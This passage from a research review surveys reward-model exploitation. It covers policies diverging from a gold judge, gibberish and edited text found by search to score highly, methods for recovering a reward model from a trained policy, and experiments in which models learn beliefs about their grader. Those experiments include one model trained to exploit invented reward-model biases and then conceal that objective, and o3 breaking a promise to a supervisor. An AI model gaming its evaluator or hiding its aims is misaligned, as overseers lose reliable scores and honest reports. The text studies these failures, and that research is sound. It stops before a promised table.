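*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied a newer kind of evaluator, a language model that reads two stories and writes which is better. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of unseen pairs. Smaller judges learned from the gold judge's verdicts. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and "answer-only" judges gave only the verdict. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt,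 and training raised the probability of the story the small judge preferred relative to that of the other.

The researchers rated saved versions of each policy using Elo points, the system chess players use, once with the small judge's verdicts and once with the gold judge's. In a run where both the policy and a thinking judge had 4 billion parameters, the ratings diverged:

| Training step | Rating by the judge used in training | Rating by the gold judge |
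|---|---|---|
| 320 | 1808 | 803 |
| 460 | 1972 | 502 |

The two columns use separate scales, so ratings can be compared only within a column. Under the Elo formula, the training judge should prefer the step-460 policy's stories to the step-320 policy's about 72% of the time, and the gold judge should prefer them about 15% of the time. This is a single run and the ratings are noisy. The gold rating fell 76 points in the last ten steps alone, from 577 at step 450, but its 300-point fall since step 320 is much larger.

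This decline needed very little information about the judge. The policy trained on 192 prompts per step, which came to about 88,000 pairs of stories by step 460. For each pair, the judge could favor one story, favor the other, or give no usable verdict. The run therefore revealed at most 140,000 bits (about 17 kilobytes) of information about the judge.

The result is a rough swap test. Since the small judge learned to imitate the gold judge, the policy must have moved toward stories where the imitation fails. But the judges differ greatly in size, and the gold judge may be unreliable on stories unlike the human-written ones it learned from.

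Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories, but answer-only judges produced policies with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. A judge's accuracy on ordinary inputs did not reliably predict how accurate it would remain when a policy was trained against it. But the gold judge is itself answer-only, which may have favored the answer-only judges. When a different, larger judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the story from the answer-only side 42 times, which is too close to half to show which kind of policy was better.

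Raychev and colleagues also found that 94% of the stories from one answer-only policy began with the same line. A policy can learn to reuse an opening line without representing the judge. The gold judge rated this policy highly, so the repeated line, or something that accompanied it, scored well with both judges.

Larger policies trained with thinking judges peaked earlier, at about step 130 for 8 billion parameters and step 320 for 4 billion. Gao and colleagues found that policy size had little effect, but they measured distance from the reference model rather than training steps. A larger policy might cover the same distance in fewer steps.

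### Reward models that differ in their pretraining seed

A cleaner swap test would change only the random numbers used to build the reward model, as in the experiment with digit classifiers A and B. *Helping or Herding?* varied these numbers at two stages. Some of its reward models shared a pretraining run and used different random numbers only in the later training on human preferences, while others came from separate pretraining runs.

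One reward model overrated the answers it ranked highest. Reward models from the same pretraining run overrated them too, but those from other runs gave them lower scores. A second reward model tends to give lower scores to the answers that an imperfect one ranks highest, but this should affect both groups equally. The difference between the groups means that some of the errors came from pretraining, before the reward models were trained on human preferences.

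That comparison didn't use a policy trained on the reward model, so it concerns errors that a policy could exploit. The researchers also trained policies and sampled five answers per prompt from them. On these answers too, reward models from different pretraining runs agreed substantially less than those from the same run. A policy trained on one reward model had therefore come to produce answers whose scores depended on which pretraining run the reward model came from. This is weaker evidence than the digit classifier results, because agreement between reward models doesn't directly measure how much of the policy's gain would disappear if a different reward model scored its answers.

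Raychev and colleagues more recently ran a similar test, but they changed the judge's size and training rather than its seed. A direct replication would train two current policies on reward models that differ only in pretraining seed, then score each policy with both reward models. Pretraining a large model twice is expensive. Developers also often build the policy and reward model from the same pretrained network, so the policy starts with some of the accidental features that cause the reward model's errors. This might make those errors easier for the policy to find.

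### Drifting into errors and searching for them

In ordinary training, a policy encounters its reward model's errors while answering real prompts. Researchers can also search for these errors directly. Such a search shows which errors exist, but not whether a policy would reach them during training.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for text that a reward model scores highly but that people would immediately recognize as meaningless. They used reinforcement learning with only the reward model's scores, not its gradients, and no penalty for straying from normal text. They designed the search to explore beyond readable language and ran two versions of it against each of two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen.

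| Text scored | Llama reward model, average score | Qwen reward model, average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Gibberish, first version of the search | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Gibberish, second version of the search | 43.78 | 14.81 |

All 800 pieces of gibberish from the second search against the Llama reward model scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. That reward model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Random tokens scored badly, so not just any nonsense gets a high score. Before training, the search's output averaged −18.15 and beat GPT-5's answers about 1% of the time, so what it learned about high-scoring gibberish must have come from the scores.

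The high score isn't always a sum of small effects. In the first search against the Llama model, Zhang and colleagues cut the gibberish off at different lengths. Pieces of up to 1,792 tokens scored below GPT-5's average, but adding the last 256 tokens raised the score from about 7 to more than 30. A policy that learned by testing short phrases would have missed this jump.

An ordinary policy is very unlikely to produce such text. Suppose the gibberish is 2,048 tokens long and the reference model gives each token a probability of 1 in 10,000. The chance of writing the whole text is then 1 in 10^8192, so the policy would never sample it. A KL penalty would also outweigh the gain in reward. Always writing this one text would mean a KL divergence of about 18,900. With a penalty weight of 0.01, that subtracts 189 points, while the gibberish gains only 26 points over GPT-5's average on the Llama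 reward model. Without a penalty, a policy could still reach the gibberish gradually if each step raised the score, which is how Zhang and colleagues' search succeeded. But that search started from scrambled text, whereas a chatbot starts from fluent answers that already score well.

Policies usually learn much milder exploits. Miao and colleagues list needless repetition, excessive caution, and answers that copy the style of a good response without its substance. To detect these, they trained a reward model that compresses each answer into a small set of features relevant to human preference. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model lay far from the reference model's answers in this compressed space, while the trained policy's normal answers did not. Even mild exploits therefore produce answers that are unusual in the reward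 model's feature space. But Miao and colleagues measured only the reward model's features, so this doesn't show that the policy represents those regions of the space.

### Whether the errors transfer

Zhang and colleagues searched separately against each of their two reward models and did not test whether gibberish found with one also scores highly on the other. Both searches succeeded, so each model gives high scores to some gibberish, but the two models' errors could be entirely different.

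Pathmanathan and Huang give indirect evidence that many of a reward model's errors are specific to it. They used the reward model itself to guide a search for readable answers that clearly deserve a good score but get a bad one, or the reverse. Methods that weren't guided by the reward model, such as making random changes or prompting a language model with features that might matter, also found bad answers with high scores, but they were much worse at finding good answers with low scores. This suggests that some errors are hard to guess without access to the reward model, though it doesn't directly test whether errors transfer between reward models.

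Whether the errors a search finds transfer to other reward models also depends on how the search is designed. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier method, Adv-RM, that looks for responses that one reward model scores highly and others don't. It therefore favors errors that don't transfer, much as Nakkiran's search did for image classifiers. The results on pretraining seeds suggest that transfer should be more common between reward models from the same pretraining run. Ordinary policy training doesn't favor either kind of error, since each update depends only on the score.

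### Training reward models to resist attack

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, provide some evidence that fixing the errors a search finds in a reward model makes a difference to RLHF. It would make no difference if searches and ordinary policies exploited entirely different errors. They trained reward models with extra examples of altered text and penalized any increase in score that the alterations caused. To test these models, they took answers that people had rejected and edited them step by step until the reward model scored them higher than the better answer, or 512 steps had passed.

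| Type of edit | Success against the ordinary reward model | Success against the hardened one |
|---|---|---|
| Simple spelling and word-order changes | 93.3% (98 steps) | 62.7% (276 steps) |
| Word swaps guided by the input gradient | 95.3% (94 steps) | 64.7% (272 steps) |
| Plausible word substitutions | 99.3% (49 steps) | 97.0% (83 steps) |

The averages in parentheses count each failure as 512 steps. Against the ordinary reward model, the search guided by the gradient was hardly faster than one making simple spelling changes, and a search using plausible substitutions took about half as many steps as either. A search evidently doesn't need the gradient to find errors when it can score many candidates at each step. The hardened reward model was still far from secure, and its average accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was almost the same as the ordinary model's, at 62.9% compared with 63.3%.

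The researchers then trained chatbots on both kinds of reward model. Chatbots trained on the hardened reward models stayed closer to the reference model. An independent AI judge preferred their answers to those of chatbots trained on the ordinary reward model, by 46.1% to 39.9% with the stronger KL penalty and 46.3% to 42.6% with the weaker one. The rest were ties. These differences are small but statistically significant.

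A better reward model might produce better policies for reasons unrelated to its resistance to attack. Tamber and colleagues' results partly address this. Their most strongly hardened reward model had a slightly higher loss than the ordinary one when predicting human preferences on held-out data, yet the policies trained on it did better. This is most likely because hardening removed some errors that the policies would otherwise have exploited. These need not be the errors that the searches found, because training a reward model not to reward small edits may also make its scores steadier on answers that no search had reached. Tamber and colleagues tested whether resistance to one kind of edit carried over to others, but not whether text edited to fool one reward model also fools another.

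## Recovering the reward model from the trained policy

In the recovery test, researchers try to rebuild the reward model from the trained policy to see how much of it an outsider could recover. Scoring the policy's answers with a second reward model can show that the policy has adapted to the first, but not how much of the first is recoverable. The recovery test has an unusually solid theoretical basis for language models because, under ideal conditions, a policy's probabilities determine the reward of every possible answer, apart from one unknown constant for each prompt.

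### The log-ratio formula

Let π_ref(y|x) be the probability that the reference model gives to answer y for prompt x, and π(y|x) the trained policy's probability. Reward training with a KL penalty of weight β maximizes the average, over the answers the policy writes, of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

To find the best policy, multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescale so that the results sum to one:

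π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref · exp(r/β) over all answers to the prompt. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the objective turns its average into

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π\*)

The policy can't change Z(x). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\* itself. An ideally trained policy therefore satisfies

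r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) credits the formula to the 2023 paper that introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on people's choices between answers without a separate reward model.

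Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and β is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Policy probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.36 | −0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.22 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.33 |

The fourth column adds up to 3.78, which is Z, and dividing by it gives the policy's probabilities. In the last column, B is 1 above A and A is 1 above C, as in the rewards. Adding log Z, which is 1.33, to that column would give the rewards themselves. But someone with only the two models can't calculate Z, because rewards of 101, 102 and 100 would have produced the same policy. If they also don't know β, they can recover the differences only up to a common scale.

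This policy contains much more than the best-answer map, which would record only that B is best.

### Where the formula breaks down

Recovering the rewards requires the penalty. With β at 0.1 instead of 1, the ideal policy would write A about once in 13,000 answers and C about once in 730 million. Someone who could read the exact probabilities could still recover the rewards, but someone who could only collect samples would see B almost every time. With no penalty, the ideal policy always writes B, and the size of B's reward advantage can't be recovered.

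Recovering the reward differences also requires training to finish. If it stopped when each probability in the table had moved halfway to its final value, the log-ratios would put B 0.54 above A, and A 0.31 above C. The order would still be right, but the two gaps would no longer be equal. GRPO adds another distortion by dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, so even a fully trained policy would give reward differences on a scale that varies from prompt to prompt.

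The most serious problem is probably that the policy never writes some answers, so score-only training can change their probabilities only as a side effect of updates on other answers. Zhang and colleagues found gibberish that one reward model scored about 26 points above its average score for GPT-5's answers. With β at 0.01, an ideal policy would raise the gibberish's probability, relative to that of an answer with GPT-5's average score, by a factor of more than 10^1000. But a real policy never samples the gibberish, so it gets no feedback that would cause this increase, and its log-ratio for that text gives no information about the reward model's error. Recovery is therefore most likely to miss the reward model's most extreme mistakes.

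### Which rewards a policy can identify

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much different kinds of behavior reveal about a reward. They studied agents that take a series of actions in an environment with finitely many states, and assumed unlimited data.

A policy that takes only the best actions identifies very little. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if it sometimes takes each of the best actions, it fits every reward under which those same actions are best, and no others. Policies that choose at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with an action's value, reveal much more. They leave only two kinds of change to the reward undetectable:

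- **Redistribution** moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping their average the same.
- **Potential shaping** adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ can be any function of the state that is zero where the process ends, and γ is the rate at which future rewards lose value.

For a chatbot, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Each action has only one outcome, so redistribution can't change any reward the chatbot receives. Potential shaping still applies. Skalse and colleagues assume γ is below 1, but chatbot training often sets it to 1. Shaping then adds each state's Φ on arrival and subtracts it on departure, so over a complete answer everything cancels except −Φ(prompt), which is the same unknown constant per prompt as in the log-ratio formula.

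An outsider could therefore recover the relative scores of complete answers, but not how the reward was divided within an answer. For example, giving 2 points for a complete answer would produce the same ideal policy as giving 1 point for its good opening and 1 for the rest, if later rewards for other answers with that opening were adjusted to keep their totals the same.

Recovery can also fail when the environment changes, as in the example of the button and the lamp. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's possible outcomes change, a reward that perfectly explained the old behavior can assign any average value to that action in the new environment. This matters little for a chatbot that only writes text, because adding a token always has the same result, but it matters more for an agent that works with files or websites.

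### Rewards recovered from toxicity training

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward from behavior. With language models, researchers often use it as a training method. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a version in which a reward model learns to distinguish expert demonstrations from the policy's answers, while the policy learns to imitate the demonstrations. This is similar to how a GAN's discriminator and generator are trained against each other.

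Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to audit trained models. They trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward model. To recover the reward, they added one linear layer to the frozen base model and used max-margin IRL to train that layer to score non-toxic text above toxic text by a clear margin.

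On labeled online comments, the recovered rewards were 84.15% accurate for the smaller model and 88.52% accurate for the larger one. Their F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, were 82.36% and 86.19%. Both recovered rewards matched the human labels slightly better than the original reward model did.

That last result is evidence against the recovered rewards being copies of the originals, since a perfect copy would make the same mistakes and so have the same accuracy. Suppose the original classifies 85 of 100 comments correctly and the recovered reward classifies 88 correctly. If the recovered reward's 12 mistakes are all among the original's 15, the two disagree on 3 comments. If they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 27. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so they don't show how closely the recovered reward matches the original. A reward that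 had learned only to recognize toxicity, and nothing about the original's particular mistakes, would also score well.

The recovered rewards may have drawn most of their information from human labels rather than from the change in the model's behavior. The paper's description suggests that they were trained on comments people had already labeled toxic or non-toxic, which stood in for text from before and after reward training. The larger model's probability of writing toxic text on a standard set of prompts also fell only from 23.65% to 22.16%, while the smaller model's fell from 12.38% to 6.71%. Yet the larger model yielded the more accurate reward, which is hard to explain if the information came from the change in behavior. A larger base model probably just gives the linear layer better features.

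The accuracy figures are uncertain too. A separate error analysis for the smaller model reports that its recovered reward correctly classified 99.2% of non-toxic test comments but only 50% of toxic ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, that gives an accuracy of 74.6%, well below the 84.15% figure.

Joselowitz and colleagues also observed the identifiability problem. They saved 60 versions of the recovered reward during one run. Eight versions for the smaller model had F1 scores above 80% but assigned different rewards, with some mainly penalizing toxic text and others mainly rewarding non-toxic text. They consider this variety useful because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but it is a serious limitation for anyone trying to find out which reward model trained the policy.

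*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by members of the same group, used a better design. For each model, Patel and colleagues collected 20,000 pairs of completions, one from before reward training and one from after, and trained a separate network to prefer the later one. Some versions put extra weight on pairs that the network ranked wrongly or scored almost equally. They also measured the distance between the recovered and true rewards, after adjusting both for scale and average level. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and two unrelated sets of bell-shaped scores would be about 1.4 apart.

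| Method (all use maximum-entropy IRL) | F1 score | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on wrong or nearly tied pairs | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Extra weight on errors found using true toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

The recovered reward that classified text best was further from the true reward than the standard recovered reward was, so a recovered reward can get better at the task while matching the evaluator less closely. (The paper's text reports the smallest distance for the method that produced that reward, but its table contradicts this.) The method that came closest to the true reward had been given toxicity labels, so its advantage did not come from the policy's behavior alone.

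### Telling tuned answers from untuned ones

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, estimated the log-ratio from samples alone, without either model's probabilities. For each prompt they mixed one answer from the tuned policy with four from the baseline model, then trained a new network to pick out the tuned policy's answer. The network gives each answer a score R and picks answer i with probability

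exp(R_i) / (sum of exp(R_j) over all five answers)

The true probability that a given answer came from the tuned policy is proportional to π/π_ref, so the best possible scores are the log-ratios, up to a constant for each prompt. In the three-answer example, suppose the network is given one A and one B, one from the tuned policy and the other from the reference model. The ratios are 0.72 for A and 1.96 for B, so the probability that B came from the tuned policy is 1.96/(0.72 + 1.96), or 73%. The rewards of 1 and 2 give the same probability, since e²/(e¹ + e²) is also 73%.

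Beigi and colleagues tried this on policies trained with five known reward models. In their introduction, they report a correlation of at least 0.89 between the recovered and true rewards in every case, and say that policies retrained on the recovered rewards came within 2 percentage points of an even win rate against the originals. Their detailed results are somewhat weaker, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89 and win rates, judged by GPT-4, from 45.8% to 49.2%. These are still good results for a method that has no access to the reward model.

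They also compared several ways of re-creating a tuned policy from its answers:

| Policy | KL divergence from the tuned policy | True reward | Win rate against the tuned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0458 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Trained to imitate the tuned policy's answers | 0.0442 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Trained with DPO to prefer the tuned policy's answers | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
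| Tuned policy | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

Training on the recovered reward produced 94% of the original gain in reward, but the resulting policy was about half as far from the tuned policy as the baseline was. A similar reward and a nearly even win rate therefore don't mean the two policies behave the same way. Some of the remaining distance may be ordinary variation, since two policies trained on the true reward would also differ.

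The correlation of 0.87 may also not be specific to the reward model used in training. Reward models trained to recognize good answers tend to agree with one another, so a recovered reward could correlate well with the true one by capturing general quality. Comparing results across the five experiments would test this. If the method recovers a particular reward model, each recovered reward should match the reward model used to train its policy more closely than it matches the other four. Beigi and colleagues don't report this comparison. A stricter test would use reward models that differ only in their pretraining seed.

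There is some evidence that the recovered rewards include errors. When the recovered reward was broken down into features, some were unusually active on answers known to exploit the reward model. In a test where the reward model favored long answers, there were 22 such features, including ones for needless elaboration, restatement, caveats and padded lists. A reward that had captured only the intended task should not favor padding. In another test, where the reward model favored excessive caution, there were 19 features for refusals, hedging and safety phrases.

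Many reward models share these broad errors, and the method needs examples of exploitation to find them. A network that learns to recognize a verbose policy will also learn that length matters, whatever made the policy verbose.

The same ambiguity affects every method based on log-ratios, since anyone can calculate a log-ratio between two language models. If a developer fine-tuned a chatbot on Shakespeare, the log-ratio would give high "rewards" to Elizabethan English. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that ordinary training on written examples is equivalent to a form of IRL, and recovers a token-by-token reward from models trained only to imitate. Recovering a reward therefore doesn't prove that there was ever a reward model. The same applies to the reward-like function that Nuti and colleagues extracted from Safe Stable Diffusion.

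### Why log-ratios make poor reward models

If a policy's log-ratios contain a reward model, they should work as one. Razin and colleagues compared such implicit reward models with ordinary ones, which they call explicit because a separate output layer calculates the score. "Explicit" describes how the reward is computed, not whether the policy can query it. They trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with the same loss function.

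In one experiment, explicit and implicit reward models learned to prefer four answers that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both ranked these answers perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked about 2% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had systematically reversed the preference.

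Suppose training teaches a model to prefer the one-word answer "yes" to "no", and the test is whether it also prefers "sure" to "never". An explicit reward model scores an answer from the network's internal representation of it. "Yes" and "sure" have similar representations, so raising the score of one raises the score of the other. An implicit reward model uses a log-ratio, which depends on the probability of the exact word. If only the final layer is trained, the update raises the logit for "yes" and lowers the one for "no", but leaves those for "sure" and "never" unchanged. The probabilities of "sure" and "never" then change by the same factor, so their log-ratios remain equal. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model stays at 50% accuracy on unseen words in this simplified setting. The effect can be worse with longer answers, because making one wording more likely can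 make another wording of the same idea less likely.

The disadvantage was smaller with realistic data, and in one case it reversed. The table gives average accuracy across six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward models | Implicit reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
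| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar answers | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different set of mathematics answers | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models are particularly sensitive to wording, but they don't generalize worse in every way. In the recovery test, a policy's log-ratios could therefore misjudge a paraphrase that the original reward model would have scored correctly. The mismatch would reflect how the policy stores its preferences rather than an error inherited from the evaluator.

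Razin and colleagues also found that log-ratios can contain information that never shows up in a policy's answers. They trained a model to compare routes through a network of points, where a correct route visits every point once and returns to the start. Its log-ratios identified the correct route in 99.3% of new test pairs, but the model couldn't produce a single correct route. This is possible because a log-ratio measures relative change. If training raises an answer's probability from 10^−20 to 2.7 × 10^−20, the log-ratio is about 1, but the answer will still almost never appear. A method that relies on samples, such as IR³, would miss this information.

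All of these models trained on pairs of written answers, so they received feedback on answers they would never have produced. A policy trained on a reward model's scores gets feedback only on its own answers, so its log-ratios for other answers may be much less informative.

### Looking for feedback inside the model

A probe might find the reward inside the policy. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) looked for "learned feedback patterns", changes in a model's activations that reward training produces and that improve its performance on the training task. In their main experiment, three small language models learned to write positive movie reviews. The reward came from a fixed list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4, not from a neural network.

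For each model, the researchers took activations from the five layers that had changed most and used sparse autoencoders to convert them into more interpretable features. They trained a probe to predict how far the activations for a positive or negative word were from those for a neutral word, then compared the probe's predictions with the words' ratings.

The probes recovered very little of the ratings. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.042, 0.093 and 0.023 for the three models. Only the 0.093 was statistically significant, and it means that the probe put a pair of words in the right order about 55% of the time. The probes were much better at telling positive words from negative ones, getting 76% to 92% right depending on the model and the type of word. These results are hard to reconcile, since a probe that gets most signs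 right should also rank most positive words above most negative ones. Marks and colleagues mention that their training data were heavily imbalanced, which may be part of the reason.

On simpler tasks, where models were trained with DPO to be helpful and harmless or to be toxic, a probe identified whether a text would have received positive or negative feedback at least 99.8% of the time. But nearly any language model can tell toxic text from harmless text before any reward training. Marks and colleagues don't report results for the same probe on the untuned models, which would be needed to show that reward training added the information. DPO also uses no separate reward model, so these models had no learned evaluator to represent.

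Their evidence that the models use these features is limited. They asked GPT-4 to identify features related to the training task, then set those features to zero and measured the reward again. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. So two of the models probably use some of these features when they write. But a model needs features for positive and negative language to write a positive review at all, so zeroing them could lower the reward even if the model had no representation of how its answers would be scored.

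One small experiment did use a learned evaluator, a neural network that classifies the sentiment of movie reviews. GPT-4 described 21 of 50 features in the tuned model as detecting opinions or reviews of movies, compared with 13 of 50 in the base model. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this can't show the model had properly internalized its reward model. Overall, their results are mostly correlations. There is some sign that the models use sentiment features, but no direct evidence that they use a stored score.

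### Whether the policy can use what an outsider recovers

Even a perfect reconstruction of the reward model wouldn't show that the policy itself can use the recovered information to predict how the evaluator would score a candidate answer and act on that prediction.

All of these recovery methods compute the score outside the policy. Beigi and colleagues train a new network, and Joselowitz and colleagues add a new layer to the base model. The log-ratio formula compares the policy's probabilities with those of the reference model, and a chatbot normally runs without its reference model. In the three-answer example, the policy's probabilities of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05 don't determine the rewards on their own. If the reference model had given all three answers equal probability, the same policy would imply that B's reward was 0.49 above A's, and A's 1.92 above C's.

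A defender of the log-ratio approach could reply that a language model calculates a probability for every next token, including those it doesn't choose, and so compares alternatives in a way that reward training has shaped. Whether this counts as consulting a model of the evaluator depends on what an explicit representation requires, which philosophers and AI researchers dispute. The recovery experiments can't settle this question, because a policy consisting only of habits could produce the same probabilities as one that scored each answer internally.

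## Language models that hold beliefs about their grader

A language model may learn a good deal about what reward models favor from pretraining text, before it receives any scores. If it later adapts its answers to its evaluator, the knowledge it uses could have come from text, from reward training or from both. Several recent experiments give models documents containing false information about an evaluator, which makes it easier to tell these sources apart.

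In this research, a belief is information that a model can state when questioned and that can change what it does. A grader is any automated process that scores a model's output. The term covers reward models, but also programs that just run tests on code and aren't learned evaluators.

### Documents about invented biases

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) described a model trained to exploit reward-model errors described in its training data. Four teams then investigated the model to identify its hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which anyone can download.

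Llama was first trained on Anthropic's synthetic documents, which describe 52 invented biases of reward models as if researchers at Oxford had discovered them. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and to Python code with unusual variable names, and they penalize health advice that recommends seeing a doctor.

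The next stage rewarded the model for acting on these claims. The researchers sampled six answers to each of many ordinary chat prompts. For four of them, they told the model to maximize the reward model's score and supplied an opening passage in which it began planning how to exploit the biases. The model wrote the other two without this help. An AI judge with a list of the biases counted how many each answer had exploited. This count served as the score, and no reward model with these biases ever existed. The researchers then removed the planning and used DPO to make the two highest-scoring answers more likely relative to the two lowest.

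The researchers held five biases out of this stage by discarding any answer that exploited one of them or had an opportunity to, and trained on 46 others. (The remaining bias, a penalty for admitting that RLHF can distort a chatbot's behavior, had a separate stage that taught the model to hide its objective.) They then tested the model on the five held-out biases and five of the trained ones, with 100 prompts for each. DPO had increased exploitation of both groups.

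Suppose chocolate was among the held-out biases. DPO might have rewarded the model for recommending movies and writing numbers with needless decimal places, but never for adding chocolate. A model that had learned only which of its past answers scored well would have no basis for adding chocolate to a Caesar dressing. To do that, a model has to combine a claim it learned only from the documents, that reward models score chocolate highly, with a more general tendency that DPO strengthened.

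### What the general tendency might be

The tendency might not involve reward models. All 52 biases came from the same set of documents, so the model could have learned to do whatever odd things those documents describe. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this with preferences that the documents didn't mention. They gave the model several news articles, including one reporting that reward models prefer, say, bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. In control versions, the article attributed the preference to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician.

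In Anthropic's version of the model, built on Claude Haiku, the gap between how often it followed a reward model's preference and how often it followed other people's grew by 11 percentage points during training. In Llama, the gap grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The Haiku model had apparently learned something about pleasing reward models in general, though the effect was modest. Llama's success on held-out biases may have depended mostly on the documents.

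Role-play is another possible explanation. Most of the high-scoring answers probably came from a model instructed to act as a reward maximizer, and DPO trained it to give similar answers without those instructions, so it may have learned to stay in that role. But even a model playing a role has to retrieve what reward models supposedly like before it can act on it, so role-play is compatible with having a model of the evaluator. The more serious limitation is that the researchers supplied both the beliefs and examples of acting on them. The experiment shows that a language model can connect the two, but not whether ordinary reward training would produce the same result.

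The training method also mattered. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the trained biases more than before and the held-out ones less. They suspect their filter missed some answers where a held-out bias could have applied. If a chocolate-free recipe slipped through, imitation would teach the model to write chocolate-free recipes. DPO would compare that recipe with another answer that probably also lacked chocolate, so the model would learn nothing about chocolate from the pair. A model can therefore fail the held-out test because training suppressed a behavior, even if it still knows what the documents claimed.

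The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to examine the finished model, which had by then learned to hide its objective. One of the 20 features most active at the start of the model's replies was also active when the model added an unneeded decimal point, recommended a movie or encouraged people to vote. The same feature was active on the documents' descriptions of the biases. In the original Llama, the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including text about AI.

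One would expect a shared feature if the model had linked the separate behaviors to the claims in the documents. But the researchers didn't report switching the feature off, so it may accompany the behavior without causing it. The feature could also represent "material from those documents" rather than anything about how a reward model scores answers.

Before the model learned to hide its objective, it could explain some of its habits. When asked why it had given a probability as odds as well as a percentage, it attributed this to a bias in the reward models used for training. After the final training stage, it called the odds format a helpful way to express probabilities. A model's reports about its grader are therefore poor evidence of what it has learned about that grader. Even the earlier answer mainly shows that the model remembered the documents.

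### Changing what o3 believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues used documents that describe what a grader rewards but never show an AI acting on that information, so a model can't learn the behavior by imitating the text. They then observed whether the model acted on its new belief, which makes this the changed-evaluator test.

Most of their experiments concern harmless choices of Python style, such as single or double quotation marks. In the documents, OpenAI's code grader prefers one style and another authority prefers the other. The second authority is the community of users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. European Union law served as a control because it has little to do with how a model normally writes code. The researchers used about 4,600 documents for each authority's preference and trained two copies of the model, with the preferences reversed in the second.

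They then compared how often the two copies used the style in question. The difference between the raw percentages can be misleading, because a style that a model already uses 98% of the time can hardly become more common. They therefore converted each rate p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and subtracted:

gap = log-odds when the grader prefers the style − log-odds when the other authority prefers it

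A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The measure was checked on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one users and one OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, and this version had learned its new role less thoroughly than the other two.

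The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. The experiment fine-tuned 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions per pair. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favor of the grader grew between the earliest and latest versions, whichever authority it was paired with. For pairs without the grader, the gap changed much less. The growth in the grader's favor was clear on short programming problems, but weaker and less consistent on longer tasks from a standard coding benchmark.

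Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In this task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish its work without using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each percentage based on about 300 attempts.

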